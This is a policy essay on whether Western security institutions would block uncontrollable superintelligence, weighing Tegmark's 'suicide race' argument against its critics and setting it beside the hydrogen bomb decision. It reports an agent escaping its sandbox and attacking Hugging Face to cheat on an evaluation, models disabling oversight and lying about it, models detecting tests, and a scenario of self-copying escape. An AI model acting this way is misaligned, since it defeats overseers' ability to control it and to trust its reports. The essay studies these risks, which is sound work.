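# Would national security establishments block the development of uncontrollable superintelligence?

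## What exactly is the claim, and who would do the blocking?

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who fear the result expect Western armed forces and intelligence agencies to prevent it. They reason, as the physicist Max Tegmark has, that a machine nobody can control threatens the state that builds it, and that these institutions exist to protect the state.

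That is really several predictions about different people, and they are not equally easy to believe. Pulling them apart takes some vocabulary first.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term is used loosely. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level "or superhuman-level" intelligence (Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*), a definition that includes superintelligence. This report keeps the two separate, though superintelligence could follow AGI quickly. A company with an AI as good as its own researchers could run many copies of it to design a better AI, which would then design the next. Researchers call this runaway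 process an intelligence explosion.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard because developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can instil something slightly different from what the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review backed by more than 30 countries, gives an example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This mistake is harmless in a game, but a comparable one would be worrying in a system more capable than the people supervising it.

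Loss of control is a situation in which AI operates outside human control and people cannot regain it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the company was testing it. The agent got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Some people dismissed the episode as a marketing stunt. Loss of control would look like a larger version of this incident, in which a far more capable agent copies itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries before anyone notices. Switching off the original would not stop the copies, and the people hunting for them would be worse at hacking than the agent.

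An uncontrollable system is one that its builders could not reliably direct, correct or shut down. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses nearly the same wording, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it in a survey of definitions.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. People decide the setting, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that they could also cause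 loss of control on purpose by releasing highly autonomous systems.

The same document also counts it as loss of control when people passively hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The claim about security institutions fits this case badly. An agency can try to halt a project, but it is much less clear what it would halt if thousands of offices, including its own, each relied on AI a little more every month. The rest of the discussion therefore concerns active loss of control, where a particular system escapes or resists the people in charge of it.

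### Who advises and who decides

A country's national security establishment consists of its defence ministry, armed forces and intelligence agencies, plus the officials who coordinate them for the head of government. In the United States, that means the Department of Defense and the services under it, agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, and the National Security Council staff, which the president's National Security Adviser runs. The British equivalents are the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces, the three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) and a National Security Council of senior ministers under the prime minister.

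Neither establishment has sole responsibility for AI. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, and not to the Ministry of Defence. A British decision to block a system would therefore have to involve more than one department, and coordination between departments is a long-standing weakness. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told a committee of the UK Parliament that she conceived the National Security Council partly because of the shortcomings of the "lead department" model, in which one ministry takes charge of each risk.

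More importantly, these bodies mostly advise. Presidents and ministers decide, and legislatures pass the laws and approve the funding. Legislatures also scrutinise, but with limited force. For example, when Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy criticised gaps in the government's plans in March 2026, it received a written reply in June, which it published in its *First Special Report* (2026).

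In Washington, advice and decisions about AGI have already diverged once. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's National Security Adviser, began scenario planning for the arrival of AGI. Participants from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office met in the White House Situation Room and played out how the United States and China might act in a race. Their conclusions remain secret, but Sullivan came away thinking it "a distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI risk was correct. After the presidency changed hands, the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that did not mention AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman systems.

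That sequence could have happened without the analysts changing their minds. Sullivan was a political appointee, and the people who replaced him and his colleagues saw losing the lead to China as the main danger. "The establishment" is therefore hard to predict, because the top officials who advise the president leave when the president does, even though career staff stay for decades.

### Four predictions in one

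Anyone who expects security institutions to block uncontrollable superintelligence is predicting that they would do four things:

1. see such a system as a threat;
2. decline to build one themselves;
3. stop a domestic company from building one;
4. stop a foreign state from building one.

Each of these can come true without the next. Suppose a lab's new model keeps disabling the software that monitors it. Intelligence analysts recognise the threat from test results and warn the president that nobody could switch the system off once it spread. The defence department may still order its own version, arguing that a rival is six months behind and will build one regardless.

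Suppose instead that the generals want nothing to do with superintelligence. The lab carries on, because it has private investors and does not need the military as a customer. The president likes what AI is doing for the stock market and does not intervene, even if the law allows it.

Even if the president orders the lab to stop and the lab obeys, the order has no force in another country's data centres. Stopping the work there would take a treaty, which the president may judge impossible, or sabotage or war, which the president may judge too dangerous.

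The steps also don't have to happen in that order. A government could sabotage a rival's project while speeding up its own. That would fulfil the prediction about foreign states but contradict the one about restraint at home, so an advocate of the original claim would hardly count it as a success.

The easiest of the four claims to believe is that national security establishments would see the threat. One contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on a possible loss-of-control "warning shot" argues that the danger is a national security matter because the technology could undermine human agency "regardless of which nation develops it". Mitre's testimony listed autonomous AI that escapes human control among five hard national security problems. But the first problem on his list was the chance that AGI would give whoever got it first a decisive "wonder weapon", such as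 a crippling cyberattack. An official could therefore accept the whole list and treat it as a reason to develop AGI faster.

In a 1993 essay that TIME quotes, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that progress toward superintelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that the competitive advantage was so great that forbidding the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first.

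Splitting the claim into four predictions matters because a person can be fairly confident in each one and still end up with worse than even odds on the conclusion. If each prediction has an 80% probability, assuming the ones before it have come true, the chance that all four come true is about 41%. The 80% is only for illustration, and there is no reason to think the real probabilities are equal. The conclusion needs at least the last two predictions, because if the generals refuse to build the system and a company builds it anyway, the system still exists.

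### What "uncontrollable" can mean

The word "uncontrollable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that officials know a system cannot be controlled, that they suspect it cannot, or that they have no good evidence that it can. The prediction changes a good deal depending on which is meant.

If officials know that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the prediction that they would block it is close to self-evident, because hardly anyone in a defence ministry wants a weapon that is certain to turn on its owner. But they may never be certain in time. Developers learn about a model largely by testing it, and models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model that behaves differently in tests than in use could pass every check. The surest proof that a system is uncontrollable is its escape, which would come too late for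 officials to block its development.

More realistically, officials would only suspect that a system is uncontrollable, and there is already some evidence to support such a suspicion. The report describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Experts disagree about whether this foreshadows anything worse. An official with such evidence has to weigh a disputed probability of catastrophe against the gains from going ahead and against what a rival might do in the meantime. Two sensible people could reach opposite conclusions, so the prediction that officials would block development is no longer a truism and depends on incentives.

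TIME's reporter watched twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers face this choice in Intelligence Rising, a simulated race to AGI played in Paris. In the turn that TIME describes, none of the teams diverted resources to safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the rules reflect the organisers' own view that AGI is near and very dangerous, and the organisers admit that the game is a flawed way to predict the future. But the fatal decision is believable, since no player knowingly deployed an uncontrollable system.

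On the strictest reading, no system goes ahead until its builder has shown that people can control it. Engineers in other dangerous industries call this approach a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Failing to find problems is not enough, because testers with limited time or access often miss them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. The report also finds no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the developer releases a model.

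On this reading the claim would cover the most projects, because it would apply to any superintelligence project that lacked such a demonstration. This reading also looks least like current policy. The 2025 Action Plan, which left out loss of control, did acknowledge, according to TIME, that "frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It called for more research on understanding and controlling them, but also for faster construction of the data centres that run them.

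The claim that no general would ever accept an uncontrollable machine is probably true of machines that everyone knows to be uncontrollable, but those may be few. To cover the dangerous cases, the claim has to mean that officials would stop a system because they suspected it was uncontrollable, or because no one had proved it was controllable, which is a much bolder prediction.

### Companies in the lead, and little time

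Private companies are building AGI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. TIME put the combined investment of five American firms at the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if it learned from a leading lab's announcement that the lab's next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans.

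Those companies already use their own AI systems to do part of their research. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The paper also cites OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today, and GovAI reckons that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

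On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

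Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model.

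Others give somewhat later dates. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in the Wall Street Journal's magazine and puts the date at 2028 or 2029. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has named March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher, but said the company "may totally fail" to meet it. Such forecasts have also reached the defence world. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article in the trade publication Defense One, that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

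Such estimates change. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, was moving his own estimate later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Ten months later he and his colleagues moved theirs much earlier. These changes are a reason not to rely on any particular year, but they don't show that forecasters expect progress too soon, because most recent errors have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but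 only slightly.

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it describes what happens if nobody blocks development. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause across the industry and then an international agreement, partly because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. If their dates are even roughly right, the decision on the American side falls to the administration now in office, whose term runs until January 2029.

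## Why would security institutions reject a system they cannot control?

Max Tegmark makes the fullest version of the argument. He teaches physics at MIT and heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacked the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use its military lead and a promise of shared benefits to win over everyone else.

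Tegmark thinks this coalition would be running a suicide race. Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race ends badly for both sides if either one finishes. He applies the term to AGI because companies are closer to building it than to controlling it, and because AGI could set off an intelligence explosion. He quotes the computer's conclusion about nuclear war in the film *WarGames*, that "the only winning move is not to play". He thinks countries should instead build "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He says today's military AI already fits that description "because military leadership does not want to lose control of its technology".

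In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) answered that AGI itself threatens national security because it could end up controlling the nuclear and financial systems the country depends on.

Tegmark made his prediction about security officials a year later, in a debate with Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the recording, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025), he complains that people confuse two races with China. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it controls. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which no country wins. The Cold War is a fair parallel, since the United States outcompeted the Soviet Union in growth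 and technology, but neither could have won a nuclear exchange.

Tegmark expects both governments to see the difference. He says a growing number of American security officials already do, and imagines one of them hearing Amodei forecast a "country of geniuses" in a data centre and adding it to the list of countries to watch. His evidence about Beijing is thin. It includes a story from Elon Musk, who reportedly told senior Communist Party officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China in their place, and saw that many of them looked unhappy.

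In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controls would take power away from the state that built it.
3. AI that people can control would give a state most of what it wants from the technology.
4. Armed forces and intelligence agencies insist on controlling their weapons, and they treat anything that could overthrow the government as a threat.
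5. Senior officials will come to believe all this in time, and will act on it.

If all five are true, a government has a strong reason to stop superintelligence and loses little by doing so. The argument appeals mainly because it doesn't require anyone to be altruistic or to trust a rival.

### Would it take power from its builder?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works with Tegmark at the institute, defends the second premise in *Control Inversion*, a paper arguing that superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. He defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down, and he expects them to lose all of these abilities. He argues that a superintelligence with other aims would strategise faster and better than the people trying to restrain it. Even one with the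 right aims would think too quickly for them to supervise, and competition would push companies and states to hand decisions over to it.

To illustrate the problem of speed, he imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the rate of the staff. By the time this person has spent a day reading a report, the staff have had seven weeks to act on it. Even if the staff were entirely loyal, the chief executive would not be running the company in any useful sense.

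Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that parents try hard to keep their children safe, but nobody would say the children control them. An aligned superintelligence might similarly protect Americans while ignoring their president. A security official could object to that too, so the argument doesn't depend on the machine being hostile.

Security institutions would have trouble knowing when to reject a system. Aguirre describes a trend in which AI grants less power and absorbs more as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. It still grants power until late in that trend. An intelligence agency that gets a better model for finding software flaws does gain something, and will probably gain from the next model too, but it will have no instrument for detecting when the gains have turned into losses. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*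 (2026), control comes in degrees and people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. An agency could approve ten useful systems in a row, then approve an eleventh and only later find that it should have refused it.

That also weakens the third premise. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, which makes it safe by definition but doesn't establish how capable it can be. If the most capable controllable system is nearly as useful as a superintelligence, states lose little by not building one. If it is much weaker, a general will want to know what happens when a rival builds a superintelligence.

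### Do commanders want weapons that obey?

On the whole, security institutions would reject a system they cannot control, partly because commanders and operators can die if a weapon is unreliable. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, because they want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. He quotes Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command, who said "I like the man in the loop" when explaining why the new B-21 bomber should have a crew.

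Directive 3000.09, which Horowitz's office rewrote, turns this preference into a rule. According to *Machines Under Command* in The American Mind, designers must let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and must confine each engagement to the time and area the commander intended. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals would fall far short of that requirement.

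But commanders also routinely give up control of weapons. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile cannot supervise it afterwards. Some Ukrainian drones finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts the link to the operator in the last kilometre. At least 30 countries had defences that could operate in a supervised autonomous mode, according to Defense One (2015), because incoming missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each one. Commanders want such weapons to be predictable in a narrow task, so that any errors stay within that task, such as a missile hitting the wrong radar.

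Competition can erode even that standard. Paul Scharre, another specialist in military autonomy, gave 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, the example of a rival whose machines make bad decisions but make them faster. A force facing those machines has to speed up too, even if it thinks their decisions are bad. DiNapoli (2026), a serving major, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should keep meaningful human control of AI. The need to make that case suggests that not everyone in the department takes it for granted.

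Horowitz himself doubts that the people at the top share this caution. He told Schneider that the training, procedures and incentives that apply to troops in the field "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders", and he worries most about senior people who know little about AI and trust it too much. He also expects a nuclear-armed state to take fewer risks with AI when it is confident that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A government that feared losing that ability might take more risks. His article on stability covers AI for particular tasks, not AGI, so it supports Tegmark only by analogy.

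### From a weapon to a company's project

The analogy to rejecting a faulty missile is weakest on whether the military could block superintelligence, which is the point the argument most depends on. A commander who rejects a missile has test results to rely on and the authority to refuse it. But a lab training a new model does not seek the commander's approval, and Directive 3000.09 covers only the Pentagon's own weapons.

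Tegmark's story about the watch list avoids this problem, because intelligence agencies don't have to be a company's customers to regard it as a danger. Amodei makes almost the same point in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He writes that a competent security official would probably call this the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

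Yet Amodei runs one of the companies trying to build it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei warns of the danger and then commits to racing because he expects others to go ahead regardless. An official who reads Amodei's threat assessment could reason the same way.

That official could also take over the project instead of stopping it. In an interview with Jack Clark of Anthropic, the journalist Thompson pointed out that the favourite comparison with nuclear weapons implies that private companies should not control the technology. Ball raised a related worry in the debate with Tegmark. He argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would leave one authorised group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, doing the building.

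This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument, though Ball meant it as an objection to a ban. A government laboratory with guards, clearances and a general in charge looks like control to people who have spent their careers in such places, but those measures would not make the system itself any easier to control. Their desire for control is therefore at least as likely to lead them to take over the project as to halt it.

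### Impossible to control, or only unproven?

Officials might hold either belief, and the two have different implications. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, takes the stronger position that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. He doubts that any kind of control would be both safe and desirable. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains, he considers explicit control unsafe because the system takes instructions literally. If told to make sure that no missile reaches the capital, it might destroy every launcher in range, including those of neutral countries. A general who wants a superintelligence that does what it is told is asking for this kind of control. Under delegated control, the system acts on its own view of what people would approve of, without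 waiting for orders.

Few officials will accept a claim of impossibility about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Aguirre himself allows that control might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems (ones whose properties engineers have proved mathematically) that developers expand gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require reversing current priorities almost completely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on the more modest claim that researchers have described ways people could irreversibly lose control, and that nobody has proved these can't happen.

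The modest claim is easier to defend, but if it is true, the suicide race is a gamble. Suppose officials think there is a one-in-three chance that control will work. They face a two-in-three chance of catastrophe and a one-in-three chance that the winner dominates the world. Most people would refuse that bet if refusing meant that nobody took it. But an official who expects a rival to take it anyway may prefer to take it themselves.

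Tegmark wants to put the burden of proof on the builder. Regulators already ask the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors for safety figures, and he wants AGI developers to supply a quantitative safety guarantee before they deploy anything. In the debate, Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government, and that a company with such a model would probably call the government instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did.

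He wrongly put the toll at more than 100,000 American babies. Thalidomide caused birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it. The true story supports his argument better, because Kelsey refused without knowing that the drug caused birth defects. She thought the company had failed to show that it was safe, and the law let her refuse on that basis.

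So officials could block a system without believing that control is impossible, provided that somebody has the authority Kelsey had to withhold approval until the developer shows that its product is safe. The Pentagon comes close to this for its own equipment. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in critical American military systems. But no American official can apply the same test to a private lab's next model.

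### What if control is achievable, or the danger small?

Supporters of the entente mostly agree with Tegmark that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but he says they differ from him in expecting to keep control of theirs. He challenges them to publish a plan. A company with a working method would want its competitors to use it, he reasons, because it would be better off losing the race to a controlled AGI than having an uncontrolled one take over the planet. He told Ball that he and his students had modelled the most popular proposal, in which people use weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones in a chain, and that by their most optimistic estimate it failed 92% of the time. That result is a reason to distrust this method, but it doesn't rule out methods that nobody has tried.

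One reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the main disagreement is about which disaster is more likely, loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule. I think this is true of many security officials. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of permanent dictatorship if China wins, can accept almost everything Tegmark says about uncontrollable machines and still favour racing.

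Ball disagrees more fundamentally, putting the probability that AI would take over and kill vast numbers of people at about 0.01%. He later said he had made up the figure on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Still, he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. But he told Tegmark that the word "superintelligence" is too vague to put in a statute. A badly drafted ban would forbid a system that could solve the outstanding problems of mathematics, outperform every lawyer and programmer, and speed up AI research, even if it didn't threaten anyone's control.

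Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. He would be happy to start by requiring only a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the government. That deals with the drafting problem fairly well, but it still depends on officials thinking the question is worth asking. Ball said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, the justices could clear a very capable successor to today's models by nine votes to none.

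They also disagreed about runaway improvement. Ball observed that people used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and neither process ran away. Tegmark answered that people were part of each of those loops and set their pace, whereas nobody intervenes between the steps of a nuclear chain reaction. Tegmark's argument is more convincing, and has become more so as Anthropic has handed more of its research to AI.

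Apart from their merits, Ball's views matter because the fifth premise requires people like him to change their minds. He worked in the White House, took the subject seriously, and concluded that the danger was remote.

### Does a security threat make states careful?

Some scholars instead expect security institutions to speed up development, because officials who treat AI as a matter of national survival compare themselves with their rivals. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* warns that merely perceiving an arms race is likely to accelerate risky development, and reports that many politicians and defence planners in both the United States and China believe the winner will dominate the world. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states that don't put the accumulation of power first are likely to lose influence over time to those that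 do.

Tegmark can reply that these planners want superintelligence because they mistakenly think they would control it, and that they would stop wanting it if they learned otherwise. This is a reasonable answer to the *Harvard International Review*. It works less well against the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which concerns leaders who already understand the danger. *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even if catastrophe is probable, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse.

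Whether that reasoning makes sense depends on how sure leaders are that superintelligence cannot be controlled. If they knew control was impossible, they would have no reason to race, because every state would lose its sovereignty to the machine no matter who won. It is more likely that control is only unproven, in which case winning might preserve sovereignty and the Lowy Institute's prediction becomes much more plausible.

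## Does the nuclear record show restraint or risk-taking?

Governments have faced choices like this before. From 1942 on, scientists repeatedly warned that a new weapon might endanger everyone, including its owners, while a hostile rival was working on the same weapon or soon would be. Many of the minutes, letters and diaries are now public, so historians can often tell who objected, why, and who overruled them.

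### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In early 1942 the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed whether the United States could build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to make light nuclei fuse. Teller's first, very rough equations indicated that the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the scientists' debates about the weapon. A related fear was that the nitrogen in the air would burn. By the time J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley that summer, better calculations suggested that neither would happen.

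Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic project's Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck a more dramatic story in 1959. She quoted him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told her that he had approved the first atomic test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also draws on Buck's article, but reports that Compton decided in advance that the project could proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. That limit is about nine times the risk estimate in the Scientific American account.

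Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected both. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, when the physicist H. C. Dudley revived Compton's story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible". He had been slightly less definite just after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. But at the test, James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior advisers, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

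Three Manhattan Project scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, after the United States had already exploded five bombs. For a fire to spread through the air, fusing nitrogen would have to release energy faster than the hot region lost it. The scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every collision between energetic nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst point, the margin was a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to reach it. Even with a much bigger bomb, the hot electrons would lose extra energy through the Compton effect. The scientists concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). They still recommended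 more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

The people in charge did check whether the bomb could destroy the planet before going ahead, and Compton said he would have stopped the project if the risk had been too high. The results were reassuring, so his willingness to stop was never tested. Even his figure of one in three million, if he ever calculated it, would have been easy to accept in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it comes to fewer than 800 expected deaths, in a war that killed tens of millions.

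In 2025 Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate an equivalent figure, the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, and named it the Compton constant. The wartime physicists could put an upper limit on how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but nobody has a comparable limit for what a superintelligence would try to do. Any number a company produced would therefore be more like a survey of its staff's opinions than like the 1946 calculation.

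### The hydrogen bomb

Compton did face a real choice after the war. In September 1945 he sat on a panel of four scientists advising the government, with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, and wrote on its behalf that the country should not develop the hydrogen bomb. He said "we should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the bomb would cause. By 1947 or 1948 relations with the Soviet Union had worsened, and he had changed his mind and believed that the weapon "should first be in our hands".

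The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme, proposed a crash effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion, and they met in October with Oppenheimer as chairman.

None of the eight advisers at the meeting of the General Advisory Committee (1949) supported a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Once the problem of igniting the fuel was solved, the bomb's explosive power would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. Six advisers wanted the United States never to build it, because the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and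 Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspections. If the Soviets built the bomb anyway, the advisers argued, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

These men did not oppose nuclear weapons. In the same report, they recommended making atomic weapons available for battlefield use and studying how to produce more bomb material. One of them, Lee DuBridge, later calculated that about thirty atomic bombs could do the job of one hydrogen bomb against any realistic target. Allowing for the material and reactor time each hydrogen bomb would use, he thought it would be only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs for the same area destroyed.

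The military was at first less sure of what it wanted than its later memos suggest. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the October meeting that the weapon's chief value would be "psychological". Less than four weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb when the United States did not. They added that abstaining would not stop others from developing it, and that military considerations "decisively outweigh" any moral objections. In January they wrote that it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another".

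President Truman asked a committee of three whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it, and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, wanted it, so Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had the deciding vote. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and, as a colleague remembered it, asked afterwards how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 all three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting.

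The public had very little say. Truman had forbidden officials and government scientists to discuss the hydrogen bomb, though enough leaked for newspapers to argue about it. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. A poll taken around that day found 73% in favour of the bomb and 18% against, though about half of the respondents wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

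The United States tested a ten-megaton hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a weaker type in 1953 and a modern hydrogen bomb in 1955. In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) judges that the Soviet design was probably home-grown and that Soviet interest in the weapon went back about as far as America's. The Joint Chiefs were therefore probably right that American restraint alone wouldn't have prevented a Soviet bomb. We don't know whether the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have prevented one, because Truman never offered it.

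This is the nuclear episode closest to the AI case. Eminent scientists warned of a danger to the whole human race, the military wanted the weapon because a rival might get it, and the president sided with the military. The advisers also faced the problem Ball raised about superintelligence: they saw no way to find out whether a design worked except to build it and set it off. But Teller, Lawrence and much of the physics profession wanted the bomb. A president who wants to build something can usually find a distinguished expert who agrees, and AI experts are at least as divided as the physicists were.

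Tegmark has a good reply, which is that the opponents of the hydrogen bomb feared what people would do with it. Nobody thought it might pick its own targets. When the Joint Chiefs called the bomb intolerable in Soviet hands and useful in American ones, they assumed that whoever owned it would control it. They might have written a very different memo about a bomb that its owner couldn't control, but somebody would first have had to convince them that it was uncontrollable, over the objections of scientists as confident as Teller.

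### Bombs too big to be useful

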